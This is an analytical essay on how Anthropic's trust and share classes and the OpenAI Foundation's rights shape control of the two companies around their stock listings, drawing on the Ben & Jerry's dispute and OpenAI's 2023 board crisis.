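Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its board. Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose their successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

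The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. This makes them more separate from the company than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, nine of whose eleven members also sit on the board of the business. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

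The trust exercises almost all of its power through the directors it picks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but they cannot forbid the step themselves.

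Frazier had also seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer here because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release directly.

### What Nasdaq accepted

Anthropic's S-1 describes it as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts it from several rules on independent directors. A company qualifies if one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power in board elections, which is hard to measure when different holders elect different seats.

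The founders pass the test if it counts only the general vote, since they have 50.1% of it. But that vote fills only three of the seven seats. Averaged over all seven, the founders' share would be about 21% and the trust's about 57%, so the trust would be in control. Nasdaq could also treat the founders and the trust as a group, because together they can elect every director. However, they would need to be acting together, and the trust is meant to be independent.

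OpenAI does not have this problem, because the Foundation has 100% by any of these methods. Anthropic's listing makes it harder to argue that Nasdaq would refuse OpenAI controlled status, although the founders' general votes may have persuaded the exchange in Anthropic's case.

Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share immediately before completing the share sale, and Nasdaq evidently did not treat this as the kind of last-minute change to voting rights that exchanges can refuse. OpenAI could also cite this if it wanted to strengthen the Foundation's rights in its listing charter.

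### How the trust could end

From the beginning, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who helped design the trust, described this power as a "failsafe" against the trustees. It said the required majority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and a firm commitment mattered more.

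Critics wondered whether this left the trust with any real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited Anthropic's statement that stockholders could change the trust "without the consent of the Trustees". A few investors with enough stock might then be able to remove trustees they disliked.

The size of the required majority was never entirely clear. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75% of the voting power for the period before November 2025, excluding some non-voting stock and the trust's own shares. There was also a second route, which depended on majorities among the founders and the preferred investors. Reports before the listing put the later threshold at 85%.

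Anthropic's charter didn't contain a power to overrule the trust. The version in force in October 2026, which loops read, allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might have bound the trust in its choice of directors.

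Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as describing a different balance of power, in which the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees' influence presumably comes from Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain protections. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

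If Mowshowitz is right, control over the trust's future has moved from investors towards insiders. Employees would then matter a great deal. Many own stock and would gain from a higher share price, but many also joined because of the company's mission. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no formal say when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but their revolt, together with pressure from investors, helped bring him back in four days. Anthropic has given its employees a recognised vote in such a dispute.

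Even if an 85% shareholder test survived the listing, the founders could probably decide the result. Suppose that the Class F votes count towards it. No one could reach 85% without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes as well:

*(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70%*

If only Class A shares count, the founders would need just over 15% of them to block a change by themselves. Anthropic's value and share price imply that it has about 18 billion shares in all. Subtracting the known Class N holdings leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own about 1.7 billion, or 14%. They would therefore need only a few allies to block a change, at least until the founders give much of their stock away.

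In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. A buyer of Class A stock today gets little of that protection. Without the founders' agreement, the buyer can neither remove the trust nor elect a director, and in that respect is not much better off than a future OpenAI shareholder.

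The OpenAI Foundation loses its Class N rights only if its own board agrees, whereas founders and employees can apparently overrule Anthropic's trustees. The trustees also have fewer safeguards if the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders would elect three directors and the trust four, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to then run the company. He doubts that it would do so mainly for safety, since he regards it as a good governance body rather than a safety body.

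### The price investors paid

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It increased this to 980 million and, on 18 November, set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The original offer would have brought in about $61 billion at the middle of its price range, while the final offer came to $81 billion, a third more.

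Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). The underwriters used their option to buy another 147 million. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) noted that the sale was larger than SpaceX's even without those extra shares.

Trading began on 19 November. The next day the shares fell back almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, 7% above the offer price.

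Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought a further $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time. All of it was Class N, which carries no general votes. The purchases are only a limited endorsement of those terms, because most of the buyers had other reasons to invest. Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards financing they had already promised. Suppliers can protect themselves through their contracts, which ordinary shareholders cannot do.

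Investors' public doubts were financial. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes" and mentioned unknowns such as the size of the market and Anthropic's defences against competitors. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice because better chances to buy often come long after a listing. Neither man was reported as objecting to the trust or the founders' votes.

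Axios had raised the possibility in June that some investors would discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A high price does not rule out such a discount, because nobody knows what shares in the same company would have sold for with equal votes and no trust.

Any discount for Anthropic's control structure was probably already in the $70–78 price range, because the bankers who set the range and the investors they consulted knew about the structure. Reuters had reported the founders' 50.1% in September, in an article that Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reproduces, and the S-1 described all five classes on 26 October, with the price still blank. The later increase to $83 reflects stronger demand than the bankers had expected, but it does not show that investors approved of the structure.

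Past returns may have made buyers less concerned about unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's data on technology listings since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with more than one class of share outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. This doesn't mean that unequal votes improve performance, because founders of the most promising companies can insist on terms that others can't get. Anthropic is an extreme example of such a company.

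Anthropic's listing shows that a company can sell a very large amount of stock despite a special right to appoint directors. Public investors paid more than $80 billion for shares that in practice cannot elect any of its seven directors. An adviser would find it hard to tell OpenAI that nobody will buy its shares unless the Foundation gives up its rights.

I would be more careful about the price OpenAI could expect.

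Anthropic's controlling founders own about $139 billion of its stock, so they will lose heavily if the share price falls before they give it away. The OpenAI Foundation has an even larger stake, but its directors must put the mission first. Anthropic also had $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while OpenAI has been losing billions. Investors who accept an unusual structure in a company they badly want to own may bargain harder with a company whose finances worry them.

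Two days of closing prices are also little guide to how shareholders will behave in a dispute. The trust had not yet forced Anthropic to give up profit for safety while it had public shareholders. ISS and Glass Lewis will have no director elections to advise on until the company's first annual meeting after the listing, and Glass Lewis plans to drop its standard recommendations in 2027. The early price is also less informative because the public offering covered only about 6% of the company, even with the underwriters' extra shares. A fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could therefore set the price for all of it.

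### When index funds can buy

Index funds could not take part in that judgement until a provider added the stock to its index. The dates below follow from the providers' rules and Anthropic's first day of trading.

| Index | Earliest point of entry for Anthropic | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Russell US and FTSE global indexes | After five trading days, which ended on 25 November | Public share of the votes |
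| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days, which end on 10 December | The index's other usual conditions |
| S&P 500 | November 2027 | Profits and the committee's choice |

Anthropic's large accounting losses need not keep it out of the S&P 500. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion to the rising value of notes that investors could convert into stock. By November 2027, that loss will no longer fall within the four quarters of earnings that S&P adds up.

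Anthropic should easily meet FTSE Russell's requirement that public shareholders have 5% of the votes, because FTSE Russell makes an allowance for lock-ups. Without that allowance, it would fall slightly short. The public offering, with the underwriters' extra shares, amounts to about 9% of Class A stock. Since Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, the new public shareholders have roughly 4.6% of the votes, or a little more if partners hold more Class N than the known stakes. If every Class A share outside the founders' hands became tradable, the public would have about 43% of the general vote.

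Anthropic would pass even if FTSE Russell considered only board elections. Public shareholders would have 43% of the vote for three seats and none for the other four, an average of about 18% across all seven. OpenAI's public shareholders would have zero by that measure, so Anthropic's admission to the Russell indexes would not settle whether OpenAI qualifies.

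## Arguments over whether the Foundation's rights would last

Public investors bought Anthropic's shares even though a trust chooses most of its board. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's investors would take a bigger risk, because they could not dismiss the people who control the company. Other critics worry that the Foundation will keep its rights but never use them.

### Why guardians might defeat their own purpose

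Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' profits. A company might want guardians because directors who answer to investors have little reason to protect the public when that costs money. But it is hard to ensure that guardians pursue the mission. A company can reward directors for raising profits, which it can measure, but has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity. And if investors cannot remove the guardians, nobody with money at stake can correct a bad decision.

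Most earlier critics expected guardians to do too little to protect the mission. The company needs investors' cash and many of its employees own stock, so guardians face constant pressure to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians can also go too far by taking a drastic step that hurts both investors and the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker where they think it first happened.

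### The ice cream dispute

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to make an independent board responsible for the social mission and the brand. Unilever named two of the eleven directors, and the other nine chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and chose the chief executive.

The two sides kept their disagreements private for about 20 years. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The licensee also sold ice cream in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and the board wanted those sales to end. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law would not let a company sell in Israel but refuse to sell in those areas, so the decision in practice meant leaving Israel altogether. At least six American states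 ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly, although it also reported disappointing results around then.

The board did not get what it wanted either. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The board sued Unilever that year and again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum, which imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors. The limit forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

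### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board ran OpenAI's business directly. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest.

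Microsoft owned 49% of the business but learned of Altman's dismissal only moments beforehand. It joined other investors in pressing for his return and offered jobs to him and his colleagues. An OpenAI executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". About 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. On 22 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and all the directors who had dismissed him left except Adam D'Angelo.

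Fried and Reiter count this as a second case of guardians harming both investors and their own mission. The directors had put investors at risk of losing everything. Altman stayed, while some of the people most associated with caution, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

The crisis is weaker evidence for Fried and Reiter's theory than the ice cream dispute. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. If the review was right, the directors may not have been pursuing the safety mission. Fried and Reiter respond that people's motives are often hidden and that the result was the same. But their theory is about what happens when guardians pursue a mission, so the directors' motive matters.

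Investors who stayed also did well. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI's value in October 2024 as $157 billion, and in June 2026 it was $852 billion.

The nonprofit kept its legal control of OpenAI throughout the crisis. Investors and employees had no vote on who sat on its board, yet they forced most of the board out within a week.

### Why the 2025 reorganisation did not satisfy them

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's new status as a public benefit corporation gives investors little protection. On safety and security matters, profit does not count at all. On other matters, directors must balance profit, the mission and the interests of people the company affects, but Delaware law does not say how much weight each should get. Directors could, for example, give profit a weight of 20% and the other two 40% each. A court would uphold the decision if the directors were informed and had no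 conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could approve it.

Fried and Reiter also think the other shareholders' power to remove directors has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat. They read the charter as requiring votes from two-thirds of the shares the Foundation doesn't own. Not For Private Gain counts the Foundation's ordinary shares as part of the vote, which would make removal harder. If Fried and Reiter are right, removing a director would take 67% of the other shareholders' shares however much stock the Foundation held, rather than as much as 90%. The Foundation could then sell its ordinary shares without making its directors easier to remove.

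They do not expect another crisis soon. OpenAI's present directors presumably got their seats partly because they seemed likely to behave differently from the 2023 board. Rivals have also caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. In *Harvard Law*, an interview for Fortune, Gioino (2026) quotes Fried as saying that the directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy". But Fried thinks the arrangement also has to work with "successors who are not as congenial".

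### Why they preferred Anthropic

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's arrangement mainly because a supermajority of its stockholders could end the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They expected that threat to stop the trustees from going too far. The trust's purposes also include investors' returns, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's only purpose is its mission. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that trustees who fear dismissal may do too little for the public.

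The paper appeared in May 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus. It noted that the founders' stock could help block a vote to end the trust, but assumed that a listing would dilute that stock. Instead, the founders held a majority of the general vote after the listing, so the main reason for preferring Anthropic is now much weaker.

### How far three companies can carry the argument

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them need profits to pay for a school or for research. This distinction is sensible, so the long survival of foundation control at Hershey and Novo Nordisk is weak evidence of how investors would react if the OpenAI Foundation stopped a profitable product.

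But it also leaves only three cases: two failures, one of them disputed, and Anthropic, whose trust has not faced a serious test. The paper does not claim that guardians always fail, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for two decades.

The law review article *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) gives the opposite account of what went wrong at Ben & Jerry's. It blames an unchecked parent company whose motives differed from its subsidiary's. On that view, the guardians had too little power. Fried may not be fully detached about these events, since he discloses that he worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.

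The Ben & Jerry's board was also easier to defeat than the OpenAI Foundation would be. Unilever got around it by transferring the Israeli business, and Magnum then changed the rules on who could be a director. OpenAI's management would need the Foundation's approval to transfer material assets or to adopt director rules that disproportionately hurt the Class N holder. It also cannot set term limits for the Foundation's own board, which belongs to a separate corporation. The dispute is therefore better evidence that guardians can cost investors money than that investors can get rid of them.

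### The case that the right will last

Public shareholders could not vote to remove the Foundation's right, even unanimously. Fried and Reiter accept this and consider the structure risky for that reason. In a footnote, they describe the Class N right as a majority of the voting power in director elections that lasts as long as the Foundation owns one Class N share. This suggests that other shares may carry some votes on directors after all, but the Foundation's majority would still let it fill every seat.

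State officials have already defended nonprofit control once, after OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end it. OpenAI needed money, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the old business, which capped investors' profits, with a company that had no cap. After talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI removed the cap and left the nonprofit in control. The episode is probably the best direct evidence that the nonprofit's power over the board can survive a hard negotiation over money, because SoftBank got the financial terms it wanted without ending that power.

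Buyers will also know about the right before they invest. Anyone who dislikes it can offer less or buy something else, so shareholders will tend to be the people who mind it least. They would also have little basis for complaint later, since the price they paid took the structure into account. The SEC relied on similar reasoning in 1994 when it approved listings with unequal votes. The argument is less convincing for index funds, which cannot decline to buy, but their managers have not usually demanded that indexes exclude companies with unequal votes.

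These points are strong against an attack from outside but much weaker against a decision by the Foundation's own board, which can consent to a change or give up the stock.

OpenAI presents the two boards' shared membership as an advantage, saying on its website that nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board partly "to avoid fragmented governance" (quoted in Fried and Reiter). When announcing Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said that its safety committee governs practices "across all of OpenAI". Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, focuses more on money, describing the reorganisation as opening the way to "significant resources" for the Foundation.

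### Control that nobody uses

Many critics worry less that the Foundation will lose its right than that it will not want to use it. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, considers the 2025 settlement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that, for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

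Some of the Foundation's conduct supports this worry. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", according to Not For Private Gain. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes but not appointed a chief executive. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed, because its warrant for extra shares pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises steeply.

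The strongest evidence on the other side is that the safety committee has twice formally asked to delay a model, so the Foundation has used its power over safety at least occasionally. There is no comparable public example of it replacing a company director over the mission.

The attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation appointed directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general would always have the will, the means or the political strength to do so.

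### The request to the SEC

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, has written to the SEC about the listing. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two of its members, explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the coalition wants OpenAI to disclose each of its governance risks and what they could cost investors. They say the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. They are also concerned that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

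They also say that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value for the assets it gave up in the reorganisation in return for its roughly 26% stake. If it did not, a court or regulator could order OpenAI to give it more stock, at the expense of other shareholders. They report that California's attorney general, replying to a public records request, has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

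Granting the request for fuller disclosure would not take any power from the Foundation. It could help the Foundation later, because shareholders would find it harder to claim that OpenAI had hidden the risks. But listing ways the Foundation could reduce profits might lower the price investors offer, which would give OpenAI a reason to bargain over the right.

### Five ways the right could weaken

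| Route | Who must agree | What investors could offer | What investors could threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bargain before the shares have a price | Both boards and the existing shareholders, after notice to the attorneys general | A higher price or a larger order | A lower price or a refusal to buy |
| A charter amendment after listing | Both boards and a majority of the voting stock, after notice to the attorneys general | New money, especially in a crisis | Refusing new money, or voting against share-based pay plans |
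| Revised conditions from the attorneys general | OpenAI and each state whose conditions would change | Evidence that a higher share price would help the charity | A failed listing that reduces the Foundation's wealth |
| A court order or settlement | A judge, or the parties to the lawsuit | Dropping the lawsuit | Long and costly litigation |
| Directors who will not use the right | The Foundation's board alone | Continued support for the company | Selling shares, or trying to remove directors |

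Investors have the most leverage before the shares are priced and they pay for them. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told O'Brien that OpenAI "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs. But OpenAI can delay the offering if it dislikes the terms.

If investors valued OpenAI 10% lower because of the Class N stock, and this discount lasted, the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion would lose about $20 billion. That is 20 times the $1 billion the Foundation said in March it would spend, at least, over the following year. Directors who see the Foundation mainly as a source of grants might find this a persuasive reason to compromise. They could offer a sunset clause or a few board seats for public shareholders and still keep most of their power. Anthropic's listing makes such a large discount less likely, though OpenAI's finances are weaker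 than Anthropic's.

Once OpenAI has listed, public shareholders could press for a charter amendment, but they would still need the Foundation's written consent. Their best opportunity would come if OpenAI ran short of cash, because a new investor could then make a rescue conditional on a change of control, much as SoftBank attached conditions to its funding. The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N stock without a shareholder-approved amendment. Under the exchanges' rules, the Foundation would probably never get the same right back.

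Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general after struggling to list at a reasonable price. He expects it to ask them to modify the October 2025 agreement, and thinks Altman is good at getting what he wants.

The attorneys general insisted on nonprofit control only a year ago, so they would need a public reason to change their minds. OpenAI could argue that a higher share price would give the charity more to spend. There is some precedent for this argument, since Pennsylvania's attorney general encouraged Hershey's trust to diversify before opposing its sale of the company. If the attorneys general relaxed the conditions, as Fried predicts, that would remove an obstacle to ending the Foundation's rights, but OpenAI would still have to change its charter, and the Foundation's board would have to consent.

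The main legal challenges so far would have strengthened the nonprofit's position, or at least its finances. Musk wanted to undo the conversion to a for-profit business, and the EyesOnOpenAI members suggest that a court could award the Foundation more stock. An investor who sued to weaken that position would have to overcome the wide discretion that Delaware gives directors of public benefit corporations. While OpenAI remains private, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can sue over how its directors balance profit and mission. A settlement is more plausible than an order abolishing the Class N stock, but a settlement that changed the stock's rights would need the Foundation's agreement.

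The Foundation could keep its right but have directors who will not use it. This would require no charter amendment, shareholder vote or notice to the attorneys general. The Foundation's board chooses its own members and could gradually fill both boards with people who put the company's growth first. Investors would not have to propose candidates or explicitly threaten anyone, because every director has known since November 2023 that employees may side with investors and that directors can lose their seats even if the nonprofit keeps its formal power.

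The attorneys general would find this harder to challenge than a surrender of the stock, because each appointment could look reasonable on its own. The Foundation could also reverse course more easily, since a later board can start using the power again without anyone's permission as long as the Foundation keeps the Class N stock. Ben & Jerry's independent directors avoided open conflict with Unilever for two decades, and the public dispute began only three years after Mittal became chair.
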